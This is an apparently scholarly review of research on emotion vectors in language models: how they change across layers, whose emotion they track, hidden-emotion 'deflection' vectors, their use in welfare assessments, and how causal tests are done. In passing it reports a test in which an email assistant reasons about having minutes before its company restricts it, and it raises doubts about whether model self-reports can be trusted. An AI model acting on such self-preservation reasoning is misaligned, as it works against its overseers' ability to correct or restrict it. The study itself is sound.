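Researchers compute every emotion vector, probe and SAE feature from one layer's activations, and the results can differ between layers in three ways. Emotion information may be present at one layer and missing at another, so a model could have a clear anger direction at layer 20 and none at layer 5. The emotions may be arranged differently, with fear closest to anxiety at one layer and closest to anger at another. Even if the arrangement is the same, an emotion may lie along a different direction.

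Suppose that at layer 5 a model represents anger along (1, 0, 0) and fear along (0, 1, 0), and that at layer 20 it represents anger along (0, 1, 0) and fear along (0, 0, 1). Probes trained separately at each layer would detect both emotions perfectly, and the anger and fear directions are at right angles in both layers. But applying the fear direction from layer 5 at layer 20 would measure anger.

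Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which gives some reason to expect directions to persist, but an early layer's contribution can become a very small part of the total. In Gemma-2-27B, Hollowell measured an average activation length of about 940 at the first layer and 19,400 at layer 31. If later layers left a component from the first layer unchanged, its share of the total length would fall to about a twentieth of what it was.

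### Emotion information is there from the start

Finding emotion information at an early layer shows very little, because static word vectors, which ignore context, already carry some of it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) follows the story method of Sofroniew and colleagues with twelve emotions but replaces the model's activations with static word vectors. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a story assigned 41–51% of stories on new topics to the right emotion, compared with 8.3% for guessing. The stories avoid naming the emotion, and most of the signal did not come from emotion words.

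Early layers contain roughly this information, so probe accuracy is evidence that the model has worked out anything more only if it rises after the first layers. Bollepally and colleagues found that it did rise, peaking at layer 11.

### Does the arrangement stay the same?

Sofroniew and colleagues compared the arrangement of Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors at 14 evenly spaced layers in the central part of the model. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity of every pair of the 171 vectors. To compare layers, they treated each layer's table of similarities as one long list and computed the cosine similarity between the lists, a form of representational similarity analysis. The arrangement was fairly stable through most of the model, particularly from the early-middle to the late layers.

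Hollowell repeated this at all 46 layers of Gemma-2-27B, using layer 31 as the reference. The table gives averages over groups of layers. The valence and arousal columns show how the first and second principal components correlate with human ratings.

| Layers | Similarity of arrangement to layer 31 | Ten nearest neighbours shared with layer 31 | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 6.9 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
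| 12–21 | 0.898 | 7.1 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 8.8 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 9.8 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 9.6 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 8.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The similarity of 0.887 is only slightly above the 0.882 for the static token embeddings, so by this measure the first 22 layers hardly change the arrangement that the words of the stories produce on their own. Most of the change happens between layers 22 and 26, and the arrangement then stays almost constant until close to the end. The drop in the last few layers seems to have more to do with preparing the output than with emotion. The average activation gets much shorter between layers 42 and 43, the only large fall in the model, while most emotions keep their nearest neighbours. Hollowell doesn't treat layers from 42 onwards as comparable with layer 31.

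The arousal column does not show that the second component's correlation with arousal changes sign between layers. With the component's sign held fixed, the correlation is −0.28 at layer 10, 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and it stays positive only from layer 27. But at layer 26 a combination of the second and third components correlates with arousal at 0.71, so the model already represented arousal fairly well at that layer, though the second component alone captured little of it.

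### Early layers follow the words, later ones the meaning

The emotion vectors may respond to different things at different layers even if their arrangement stays stable. Each vector is an average over whole stories, and the difference in vocabulary between sad and happy stories is present at every layer. To see what the vectors respond to in particular sentences, Sofroniew and colleagues changed one word or number in a prompt and tracked the vectors' activation across layers and tokens.

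Two versions of a prompt differ only in whether the user says that, after ten years of marriage, things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately. In both, the couple is throwing a big anniversary party tomorrow, and the user asks what to do. At the word that differs, the difference in the "happy" reading is largest in the early layers. Over the description of the party, the reading hardly differs in the early layers but still differs substantially in the late layers. The late-layer difference is especially large at the colon after "Assistant", just before Claude replies, probably because the reply should congratulate a happy couple but help a struggling one.

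In another prompt, the user feels great, has just taken either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, and wants help getting more. The first dose is safe and the second is life-threatening. In early layers, the "terrified" reading shows no clear difference between the two doses at the digit "1" or "8". In later layers, it is higher for the larger dose, and the gap is widest at the colon before the reply.

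The negation test compares a user who says they are feeling an emotion with one who says they are not. At the emotion word, the early layers give similar positive readings in both cases, even though "not" comes earlier in the sentence and the model could already have used it. By the late layers, the reading for the negated version has fallen to nearly zero. How early the two versions differ depends on the token. Even early layers distinguish them at "now", the last word of the user's statement, but only later layers do at the colon before the reply. Tigges and colleagues had seen a similar change for the word "doubt" in GPT-2 small.

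Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that early layers represent the emotional tone of individual words and later layers represent the emotion relevant to what the model is about to write. They call the early-middle representations "sensory" and the middle-late ones "action".

Part of the marriage result is guaranteed by the setup. Both versions describe the party in the same words, so their activations at those tokens start out identical and can only diverge as attention brings in information from the earlier word. The setup doesn't guarantee that the difference becomes large only in late layers or that it has the right sign, so those findings are still informative. The Tylenol prompt is the best evidence of the three. Neither digit has an emotional tone, and the user sounds cheerful in both versions, so tone alone would not explain the higher "terrified" reading for the larger dose. But the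 marriage and Tylenol tests each use a single sentence, and we don't know how often other sentences would show the same pattern.

### Two small models with opposite profiles

In some other models, emotion features change less smoothly from layer to layer than they do in Claude. Van der Ben and colleagues computed emotion vectors at nearly every layer of Apertus-8B, which has 32 layers, and Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42. They measured how strongly the first principal component of these vectors correlated with human ratings of valence. The table shows the results for some of the layers.

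| Layer | Apertus-8B, Apertus stories | Apertus-8B, Gemma stories | Gemma-4-E4B, Apertus stories | Gemma-4-E4B, Gemma stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 13 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 17 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 21 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 31 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

In Apertus-8B, valence appears only past the halfway point and then stays. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaks before the halfway point, collapses within a single layer and stays at or below 0.21 after that. This contrast appears with both sets of stories, so it must come from the models or from how the method interacts with them. Valence stays strong through the late layers of Gemma-2-27B, so the collapse isn't a general property of Google's Gemma models.

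Apertus-8B probably does have some valence information in its first half, since static word vectors already contain so much of it. The correlation also barely changes from layer 2 to layer 8, staying between 0.015 and 0.016 with one set of stories and between 0.089 and 0.090 with the other. This suggests that something unrelated to emotion, which may be story length, dominates the first component in those layers and pushes valence into a lower one. Many transformers have extremely large activations at the first token, and van der Ben and colleagues seem to have included that token in their averages. If so, it would affect the average more in short stories than in long ones.

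### How the arrangement can stay while an axis turns

To find out whether the collapse in Gemma-4-E4B was a general reorganisation, van der Ben and colleagues used *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). It compares the dot products between emotion vectors at two layers. Let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of the vectors for emotions $i$ and $j$ at one layer, after subtracting the mean vector, and let $L_{ij}$ be the same quantity at another layer. Then

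$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables of dot products. It is 1 if the two arrangements of vectors are identical except for overall size. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change their dot products, so it doesn't change CKA.

Suppose a model has only two numbers per activation and four emotions.

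| Emotion | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | (1.1, 1) | (−1, 1.1) | (1, 1.1) |
| Calm | (1.1, −1) | (1, 1.1) | (1, −1.1) |
| Anger | (−1.1, 1) | (−1, −1.1) | (−1, 1.1) |
| Sadness | (−1.1, −1) | (1, −1.1) | (−1, −1.1) |

At layer A, the first number is valence and the second is arousal. Layer B is layer A rotated by 90 degrees. The CKA between the layers is exactly 1, but the valence axis moves from the first number to the second, so the cosine similarity between the two valence axes is 0. Projecting layer B's activations onto layer A's valence direction would give arousal with the sign reversed.

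Layer C shows that a correlation can drop sharply without any rotation. Valence is still the first number, but the emotions now differ slightly more in arousal than in valence. The first principal component therefore switches from valence to arousal, and its correlation with valence falls from 1 to 0. Hardly anything else has changed, so the CKA between A and C is 0.98.

Something like the move from A to C may have happened in Gemma-4-E4B. CKA is at least 0.73 between any two of its layers, including layers on either side of the collapse, and van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the valence information survives. This is plausible, though high CKA doesn't guarantee it. If two axes hold 90% and 10% of the variance, deleting the smaller one still leaves a CKA of 0.99. But valence was on the largest axis at layer 16, so losing it completely should have lowered CKA more. Correlating valence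 with a combination of several components, as Sun and colleagues did in other models, would check this more directly.

Apertus-8B does reorganise its emotion features between its early and late layers. The features are nearly identical by CKA within layers 2 to 11 and within layers 22 to 31. In the transition between these two groups, CKA falls as low as 0.33 with one set of stories and 0.58 with the other. Valence emerges towards the end of this transition.

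Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated a valence direction at each layer and compared them across layers. In Apertus-8B, with its own stories, the cosine similarity between any two layers' directions was at most 0.49. In Gemma-4-E4B, with Gemma stories, even neighbouring layers reached only about 0.55. They conclude that neither model encodes valence along a consistent axis.

I put less weight on this result than on the CKA figures. Each layer only adds an adjustment to the residual stream, so it would be odd for a real axis to turn that far at nearly every step. Much of the apparent turning could be noise, as van der Ben and colleagues suggest for Apertus-8B, since each emotion has only nine stories. One could check by estimating the direction twice at the same layer, from different halves of the stories. If the two estimates also had a similarity of about 0.5, a similarity of 0.5 between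 layers would not be evidence of rotation.

Comparisons between data sources and between models give better evidence than comparisons between layers that emotion vectors can have a similar arrangement but different directions. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for the six basic emotions in three models that process both text and images. For the same emotion in the same model, vectors from stories and vectors from images had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. Vectors from two different models had a similarity near 0, although the CKA between models, which measures how similar the arrangements are, was 0.94 to 1.00.

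A high CKA is easy to get with six emotions. If every emotion were equally far from every other, CKA would be 1 even with the labels swapped. Xing and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, in which they fitted a rotation to five emotions and used it to predict the sixth. Between two of the models, the predicted and actual vectors had an average similarity of 0.31, compared with about 0 for random controls. The relationships between emotions carry over, but much less precisely than one would expect from a CKA of 0.99.

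A direction can also keep working even when cosine similarity is low. When Xing and colleagues steered models processing images of faces, vectors computed from stories had effects similar to those of vectors computed from images. The corresponding test for depth would be to compute an anger vector at one layer and steer with it at another. Van der Ben and colleagues leave this to future work, so the strict kind of persistence, in which one direction works at every depth, remains largely untested for individual emotions.

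### When the features start to affect the answer

Reading emotions at a layer also doesn't show whether the model depends on that layer's features. In the latest version of their SAE study, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, ablate all of an emotion's selected features at one layer together. They then count how many correct answers change to a different emotion. (They had selected the features for strong, emotion-specific effects on the answer.)

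In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the earliest emotion features changes fewer than 20% of the correct answers, and ablating those in the final layers changes up to about 80%. Across the seven models, the maximum share of answers changed is highest for fear and lowest for disgust. Shu and colleagues also test patching, in which they copy the strengths of one emotion's features from a text about that emotion into the model's run on another text. The answer switches to the copied emotion more often when they patch later layers. Patching also works best for fear and worst for disgust.

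Shu and colleagues interpret the rising rates as a sign that emotion information becomes more concentrated in later layers, but part of the rise has a simpler explanation. If a researcher removes fear at an early layer, later layers can recover it from other features or by attending again to earlier words in the text, but no layers remain to recover it if the researcher removes it just before the output. Early features could therefore contain as much information as late ones and still look less necessary.

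### The recovery ratio

Shu and colleagues also tested whether the effect of one layer's features passes through the features of the next layer in which they had selected any. They ablate the features $X$ at the earlier layer and see how far the emotion's logit falls. They then ablate $X$ again, but this time reset the features $M$ at the later layer to the values they had in the normal run. With $s$ for the logit, the recovery ratio is

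$$R = \frac{s(X\text{ ablated},\, M\text{ restored}) - s(X\text{ ablated})}{s(\text{normal}) - s(X\text{ ablated})}$$

Suppose the logit for "fear" is 10 in the normal run and 8.5 after ablating $X$. If restoring $M$ brings it back to 9.7, the ratio is 1.2 / 1.5, so about 80% of the lost effect passes through $M$.

For fear, the ratio ranges from 73% to 105% across the seven models, and for disgust from 51% to 75%. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating one layer's fear features lowers the logit by 1.50 on average, and restoring the next group brings back 1.47. For disgust, the loss is 0.52 and restoration brings back 0.32. (Dividing these averages gives 98% and 62%, while the reported ratios are 99% and 54%, presumably because Shu and colleagues averaged the ratios of individual layer pairs.)

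The ratio can exceed 100% if the ablation also triggers compensation elsewhere in the model. Restoring $M$ then undoes the damage while the compensation remains, so the logit ends up higher than in the normal run.

Shu and colleagues interpret high recovery as evidence of a sequential pathway, with each layer's features passing information to the next. But recovery would also be high if the fear direction simply stayed in the residual stream and no layer computed anything new about fear. The SAEs at both layers would then have a feature for that direction, and restoring the later feature would put back exactly what the ablation removed. Comparing the two features' directions would help to tell these cases apart. A cosine similarity near 1 would suggest that one direction persists across layers, while a low similarity would suggest that the model represents fear in a new direction at the later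 layer.

The lower figure for disgust is easier to interpret. It implies that a larger share of the disgust features' effect bypasses the next selected group, which fits the earlier finding that disgust is spread over many weak features.

### The emotion or the answer word?

In the last layers, the features in these experiments may represent words the model is about to write rather than emotions. A late "fear feature", for example, might just represent the word "fear". Ablating it would change most answers, as observed, but would tell us little about how the model understands frightening situations.

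Hollowell's results show that this is a reasonable worry. He applied the logit lens to each emotion vector at every layer of Gemma-2-27B and noted where the emotion's own word ranked among the 256,000 tokens. The median rank was about 23,700 at layer 22 and 5,400 at layer 23. The words become readable in the same few layers in which the arrangement of emotions settles, so part of what happens there may be a translation into output vocabulary. (The logit lens works poorly in early layers generally, so the high ranks before layer 22 are weak evidence on their own.)

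However, that model was reading stories that avoided the emotion word, and nobody had asked it to name an emotion. Even at layer 24 the median rank was about 3,900, so the typical vector hardly promoted its own word. The late arrangement in Hollowell's study is therefore unlikely to consist of upcoming answers. The same applies to the marriage and Tylenol prompts, where Claude was about to give advice. As Sofroniew and colleagues believe, its late layers may well have been preparing the tone of that advice, which is much broader than a single word.

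The objection is stronger against Shu and colleagues. Their test without words that predict the label rules out some shortcuts in the input, but it doesn't address the answer word, which is in the output.

The patching results are better evidence that the features represent emotions and not only words, at least for disgust. Copying disgust features into another text often changes the answer to "anger", but features that represented only the word "disgust" should change it to "disgust". The disgust features must therefore contain something that disgust and anger share, which is more like a representation of the emotion. The fear results don't favor either explanation, because copied fear features mostly produce the answer "fear", as both predict.

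One could find out whether the features represent more than the answer word by having the model answer with arbitrary letters, such as B for fear in one prompt and E in another. If ablating the same features made the model less likely to choose whichever letter stood for fear, they would have to represent more than the word. Shu and colleagues always used emotion words as the labels. I suspect the answer word explains a good part of the rise from 20% to 80%, but not the differences between emotions, since all six labels would benefit from it.

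### Choosing a layer

Researchers often choose the layer where emotions look most distinct. Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, recorded emotional patterns in Gemma 3 1B and later injected them as a kind of emotional memory. Emotions were more distinct at layer 22, where their average cosine similarity was 0.88, than at layer 13, where it was 0.94. Layer 22 also had 310 SAE features active on emotional text but not on neutral text, so Glover injected the patterns there.

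The fall in similarity from 0.94 to 0.88 suggests that emotions become slightly more distinct in later layers, but it is based on only eight emotional texts, one for each emotion. Any difference in subject matter between the grief text and the rage text therefore counts as a difference between the emotions. The similarity would also fall if later layers separated subjects more clearly.

A more careful method is to test the directions on labelled text that was not used to compute them. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* does this with two datasets and seven emotions. For each layer, it measures how well each emotion's direction separates that emotion from the others, and averages the result with those of the two neighbouring layers to avoid choosing a layer because of a chance high score. The layer's score depends on both the mean and the 25th percentile across emotions, which penalises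 layers that work well for joy but badly for fear. The paper uses the lower of the two datasets' scores. This procedure selected layer 14 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-3B, roughly the middle of each model.

Researchers often study the layer two thirds of the way through a model. This works for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma-2-27B, where the arrangement of emotion features is stable at that depth. In Gemma-4-E4B, that layer comes well after the collapse, and a researcher who checked only there would wrongly conclude that the model has almost no valence axis. Comparisons between models should therefore cover all layers and look beyond the first component.

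The best layer also depends on the purpose. An early layer is suitable for detecting emotional wording, but a late one is needed to detect that a cheerful message describes an overdose. For steering, a later layer isn't always better. When Shu and colleagues multiplied the strength of Llama's disgust features by eight at layer 27, the F1 score for disgust rose from 0.49 to 0.62. The same change at layer 30 lowered it to 0.29. In Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 worked better than layer 20, with scores of 0.62 and 0.51.

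## Whose emotion a direction tracks

When a user tells Claude that someone is breaking into their apartment and their phone is almost dead, the "afraid" vector is active just before the reply. This activation could reflect frightening words such as "break into", the danger of the situation, the user's fear, or the tone of the reply Claude is about to write. These usually occur together, so researchers need prompts in which they differ.

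The message about the break-in is one of the twelve scenarios that Sofroniew and colleagues used to check their vectors. Each message implies an emotion without naming it, but some contain words that are unpleasant in themselves, such as "eviction", so the check doesn't fully rule out that the vectors respond to individual words.

The Tylenol prompt is a better test. The user sounds cheerful whatever the dose, so the higher "terrified" reading at the dangerous dose can't reflect the emotion the user expresses. It could still reflect either the danger or the coming reply, since a good reply to an overdose would also sound alarmed.

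### The user's emotion and the reply's

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the reply's. In some, the user is fairly relaxed, but a sensible reply would express worry. One of these users has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. Another has had chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing, and a third plans to drive through the night after 24 hours without sleep. In other prompts, the user is upset and the reply should be calm, as when someone complains that Claude's last answer wasted their time.

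All eight prompts end with "What do you think?" The researchers read the vectors at the full stop before that question and again at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets of readings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The "loving" reading rose substantially between the two positions in every prompt, whatever the user's mood.

They then had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over those tokens. Readings at the colon correlated with readings in the reply at 0.87 (about 76% of the variance), compared with 0.59 (about 35%) at the full stop. So just before Claude replies, an emotion vector mostly reflects the emotion of the reply.

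Token position partly explains the gap between 0.87 and 0.59. A model's activations at one token can't depend on later tokens, so at the full stop the model has not yet processed the request for an opinion. Activations at the colon would probably also predict the reply's length or topic better than those at the full stop. A vector like "loving", which is highly active before every reply and probably during it too, could also raise the correlation without distinguishing one reply from another.

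The 0.11 probably comes from a different selection of readings. If all three correlations came from the same data, the full stop and the colon together would predict the reply's readings almost perfectly, which is implausible for eight short replies. Comparing only 0.87 with 0.59 is safer.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

Even if the reading before a reply follows the reply's emotion, the model may still represent the user's emotion somewhere else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for it in dialogues between a human and an AI assistant. They assigned each speaker an emotion at random, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant.

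Random assignment matters because the user's and the Assistant's emotions are correlated in ordinary conversations. If angry users usually got apologetic replies, a vector for the user's anger would also contain the Assistant's guilt. With random pairs, the dialogues with an angry user include Assistants with every emotion, so averaging over these dialogues mostly cancels out the Assistant's emotion.

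The researchers computed four vectors for each emotion, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn they read. The vectors formed two sets.

| | Read on the human's turns | Read on the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker vectors for an emotion are very similar, and so are the two other-speaker vectors. But for each emotion, the present-speaker vectors are nearly orthogonal to the other-speaker vectors. If the model had a single direction for "someone in this conversation is angry", the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for anger would point the same way.

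Low similarity alone would be weak evidence, because unrelated or noisy vectors in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. But noise would not explain why vectors from the human's turns match vectors from the Assistant's turns, or why the emotions are arranged similarly within each set. Fear is near anxiety in both sets, for example, even though the two sets lie along different directions.

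Neither set of vectors is specific to the Assistant. The researchers got highly similar vectors when they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", and when they presented the dialogue as a story that the Assistant was telling. They infer that the model uses the same representations for any speaker, though they can't rule out an Assistant-specific one that their method missed. It could have missed one because the assistants in these dialogues are scripted characters with random moods, and Claude's own replies might involve a representation that the scripts don't.

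Most of the experiments use the vectors from stories, which are closer to the present-speaker set. On the implied-emotion scenarios, readings from the story and present-speaker vectors share about 66% of their variance on average, but they agree much less for "calm" and "loving". An "afraid" reading from a story vector therefore mainly reflects the fear of whoever is speaking at that point. While Claude reassures a frightened user, the reading could be low even though the model represents the user's fear along the other-speaker direction.

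Bollepally and colleagues studied a small Llama model's replies as a medical assistant and found that similarity to the user's emotion roughly halved between the user's message and the reply. They used the same set of directions to measure both. If Llama also has separate directions for the other speaker's emotion, the user's emotion may have moved to those directions instead of fading.

The other-speaker vectors also seem to contain a reaction to the other speaker's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with both kinds of vector while it answered the greeting "Hi, Claude." With the present-speaker vector for "afraid", Claude wrote that it didn't know what to do and begged for help. With the other-speaker vector for "afraid", it told the user they were safe, and with the one for "angry", it apologized. Some other outputs were barely coherent, and one welcomed the user to a car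 dealership, so these examples show a tendency at best.

The angles between vectors fit this interpretation. The other-speaker vector for "angry" is closest to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry" (cosine similarity 0.36), "guilty" (0.34) and "docile" (0.33). The other-speaker vector for "afraid" is closest to "valiant" (0.27), which looks protective. But it is also near "paranoid" (0.25) and "afraid" itself (0.21), which looks more like catching the other person's fear. High-arousal emotions in one speaker tend to go with low-arousal ones in the other (correlation −0.47), while valence shows no such pattern. However, Claude wrote the dialogues and may have followed its instructions better when the two emotions made a natural pair, a bias that assigning the emotions at random would not remove.

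### Emotions that a speaker hides

People don't always show what they feel, so a present-speaker vector might represent either the emotion a speaker's words express or the one the speaker feels. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a preamble gives the speaker one emotion but the speaker displays another. In one, Cameron has been passed over for promotion again and is privately desperate about medical bills, but calmly tells a coworker that the new manager will do well. The 15 emotions form 210 pairs of hidden and displayed emotion, and the researchers used 100 dialogues for each pair.

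The researchers averaged activations by hidden emotion, hoping to find a representation of the speaker's inner state. The resulting vectors were most active where a text implies an emotion that the speaker denies or avoids. The hidden-anger vector, for example, is active when people say "I am not angry" or "it's okay" but plausibly are angry. They call these *emotion deflection* vectors.

Steering supports the name "deflection" in most of the paper's examples. In one prompt, David owes $30,000 to a man who has threatened to kill him. He says he is afraid without steering, but answers "I'm not afraid of anything" when the fear-deflection vector is added. If the vector represented inner fear, adding it should have left him at least as frightened as before. The anger example is less clear, because David stops raging about his wife's infidelity but openly says he is hurt.

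A deflection vector has very low cosine similarity with the story vector for the same emotion. It partly resembles the story vectors for what people display instead, so the anger deflection vector is closer to the story vectors for "docile" and "hurt". Removing the main components of the story vectors left about 80% of each deflection vector's length, and the logit lens still linked the remainder to the hidden emotion. This suggests that the original set of emotion vectors does not capture much of what the deflection vectors represent.

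When users insulted Claude, for example by calling its output garbage, the anger-deflection vector was active on Claude's reply and the ordinary anger vector was not. When users described an injustice, such as guards withholding water from refugees, activation of the anger-deflection vector stayed low. But it was active on some strongly positive prompts, which the researchers can't explain, and the deflection vectors for positive emotions are hard to interpret. An active anger-deflection vector is therefore some evidence that the context calls for anger and the text doesn't express it, but it would be a mistake to read it as concealed rage.

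### A local reading or a lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues describe emotion vectors as "local", meaning that each vector tracks the emotion relevant to the current phrase or the one about to come. Whose emotion it tracks can therefore change as the text moves on. In one test, Claude plays a company's email assistant and reads a message in which an executive begs a colleague to keep his affair secret. The "desperate" vector is active on the executive's plea. It is active again later, on the assistant's text, when the assistant reasons that it has only minutes before the company restricts it. When Claude writes a story, the vectors track the character's emotions, and they may return to tracking the emotion in Claude's replies when the story ends.

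This is unlike a human mood, which can outlast a cheerful sentence, and it fits the failure of the researchers' probe for lasting emotions.

A model can keep track of a character's emotional state without holding it in every activation. At each layer, the model computes a *key* and a *value* for every token. For a later token, it computes a *query*, compares it with the earlier keys, and copies information from the values whose keys match best. If the model represents a friend's fear while processing the sentence that describes it, that information remains available in the keys and values for the rest of the conversation. The current activation needs to contain it only when it helps to predict the next words.

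Sixteen prompts show something like this happening. Each says that one person feels one emotion and another person feels a different one, then mentions both people again. At the later mention, such as "her" for a calm friend, the vector for that person's emotion is low in early layers and rises in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stays low. The model seems to retrieve the emotion along with the person. (The prompts state the emotions outright, which makes this easier than inferring them from events.)

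A low "sad" reading mid-conversation therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost the information that someone is grieving. Likewise, steady sadness across a long reply could come from repeatedly retrieving the same information. Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether this differs meaningfully from a lasting state, and they accept that a lasting state may exist in a nonlinear form that their probes can't detect.

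### Disputes over the emotion words

The researchers use the term *functional emotions* for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and caused by representations of emotion concepts. They list several differences from human emotions: models have no heartbeat or hormones, the vectors apply equally to any character, and the readings are local. They defend the emotion vocabulary on practical grounds, arguing that "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern with known effects and that avoiding the word would make those effects harder to notice.

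The strongest criticism comes from two psychologists, Goldenberg and Gross (2026), who argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that emotions have two functions, interpreting a situation in light of a person's concerns and reorganising how the person processes everything else. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. Goldenberg and Gross find partial evidence of interpretation in Claude, but think that the vectors otherwise affect the output as any other feature of the context does. On their account, a consistent fear vector is a learned representation of what "fear" means.

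They support this with a meta-analysis of hundreds of brain imaging studies, which found no distinct brain region that was consistently active for each emotion. They therefore expect real emotions to vary from one instance to the next. This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because averaging 1,200 stories always gives one vector per emotion, however much the stories differ. The existence of a fear vector therefore doesn't show that fear looks the same every time.

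The argument about reorganisation is better. Goldenberg and Gross also mention that a model's structure is fixed, but that doesn't settle the argument, because the attention weights within that structure depend on the activations. Adding a fear direction at one layer can therefore change which words later layers attend to. A researcher could measure whether it shifts attention towards threats and whether the shift lasts. Goldenberg and Gross say that sustained changes of this kind, across several parts of the system, would persuade them. They don't require a body, since they already attribute emotions to groups of people.

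A psychologist argues in *The Anthropic Problem* that a study which starts from 171 human emotion words will inevitably find human emotions. The psychologist attributes the "desperate" vector in a failing coding task to avoidance learned from training that punished failure, and argues that calling it desperation hides this cause. The objection to the word list is fair, because a vector labelled "desperate" may capture only part of a richer representation of blocked goals and approaching deadlines, for which English has no single word. Sparse autoencoders don't start from such a list, but researchers still tend to label the features with familiar emotions afterwards.

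Learned avoidance is less convincing as a replacement. An aversion to failed tests wouldn't explain why the same vector responds to desperate people in fiction and promotes words like "bankrupt". Hollowell also found similar emotion vectors in a model with no assistant training. Training could still have linked failed tests to an existing representation, so both descriptions may be partly right. The proposed alternative, "trauma response", is also a term from human psychology.

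### Emotion readings in system cards

Developers publish system cards to report a new model's capabilities and risks, and some cards from 2026 include emotion readings. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview lists emotion probes among the methods of its model welfare assessment. According to *Emotion Probes*, a page of notes on the card, these probes come from stories about characters with particular emotions, as in the Sonnet 4.5 study, and the alignment assessment uses them too. *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a commentary on a later model, also covers a section on emotion activations. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 summarises the model's affect during training and deployment, but "affect" can also mean emotion expressed in the model's text.

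The assessment of Mythos Preview includes readings taken while the model answers questions about its circumstances, during deployment, and while it evaluates tasks. *Model Welfare Assessment* lists the correlation between the model's stated preferences and its emotion representations as one sign that its self-reports have become more reliable. *Opus 4.7 Part 3* similarly argues that emotion activations are harder to fake than self-reports.

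The results from Sonnet 4.5 weaken this inference. If a reading taken just before a reply mostly reflects the reply's emotion, it will tend to agree with what the model then says about itself, whether or not that self-report is accurate. A model that had learned to give contented answers would probably also have readings that indicate contentment. A disagreement between the reading and the self-report would be more informative.

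Assistant training also shifts the readings. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after it, using the same vectors. They asked the model how it felt about Anthropic possibly retiring it. Training raised the "brooding" reading, lowered the "cheerful" one, and made the answer slightly gloomier. But it changed the readings on neutral questions in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two sets of changes. A gloomy reading on a question about retirement may therefore be partly a general effect of training, and a welfare assessment would need to compare it with readings on questions unrelated to the model.

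## Testing whether emotion features cause behaviour

An emotion reading can be accurate even if nothing later in the model uses it. To find out whether a direction affects what a model does, researchers have to change the activations along it and see whether the output changes. Steering, ablation and patching change the activations in different ways, so a positive result from each supports a different conclusion.

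If steering a model by adding an anger vector to its activations makes its replies angrier, its later layers must respond to that vector. They may not depend on it in ordinary use, though, because the model might never produce an activation with such a large component along that vector.

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a particular feature. If a model stops answering "fear" once a researcher removes its fear features, those answers depended on the features. An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because other features may carry the same information.

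Patching tests whether a feature is sufficient to change the model's behaviour. A researcher copies the feature's values from a run on one text into a run on another and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The test is demanding because the other features can counteract the copied ones. When a researcher copies fear features into a run on a sad text, for example, the sadness features stay active, and the fear features have to outweigh them to change the answer.

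All three tests can succeed with a direction that represents only unpleasantness, so showing that an effect belongs to one emotion takes further controls.

### Controls for a single emotion

In the earlier four-number example, the anger vector was (0, 3, 1, 0) and the fear vector was (0, 3, 0, 1), with the second number measuring unpleasantness. Scaled to length 1, they become (0, 0.95, 0.32, 0) and (0, 0.95, 0, 0.32). If a behaviour depends only on unpleasantness, steering with one unit of either vector changes it by 0.95. A researcher who tried only the anger vector would wrongly conclude that anger specifically causes the behaviour. If the behaviour depended only on the part specific to anger, the anger vector would change it by 0.32 and the fear vector would have no effect.

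Comparing emotions of the same valence is the most informative control. Fear is a better comparison for anger than sadness is, because fear also matches anger in arousal.

Many studies use random directions instead, which is a much weaker test. In a model with 3,072 numbers per activation, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given direction, so it has almost no valence component. Steering with it shows whether a disturbance of that size is enough to change the output, so a direction for general unpleasantness would easily pass this test.

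The interventions also need to be equally strong. Emotion vectors computed by averaging can differ in length, so when two are multiplied by the same number, the longer one changes the model's activations more.

### Preferences in Claude Sonnet 4.5

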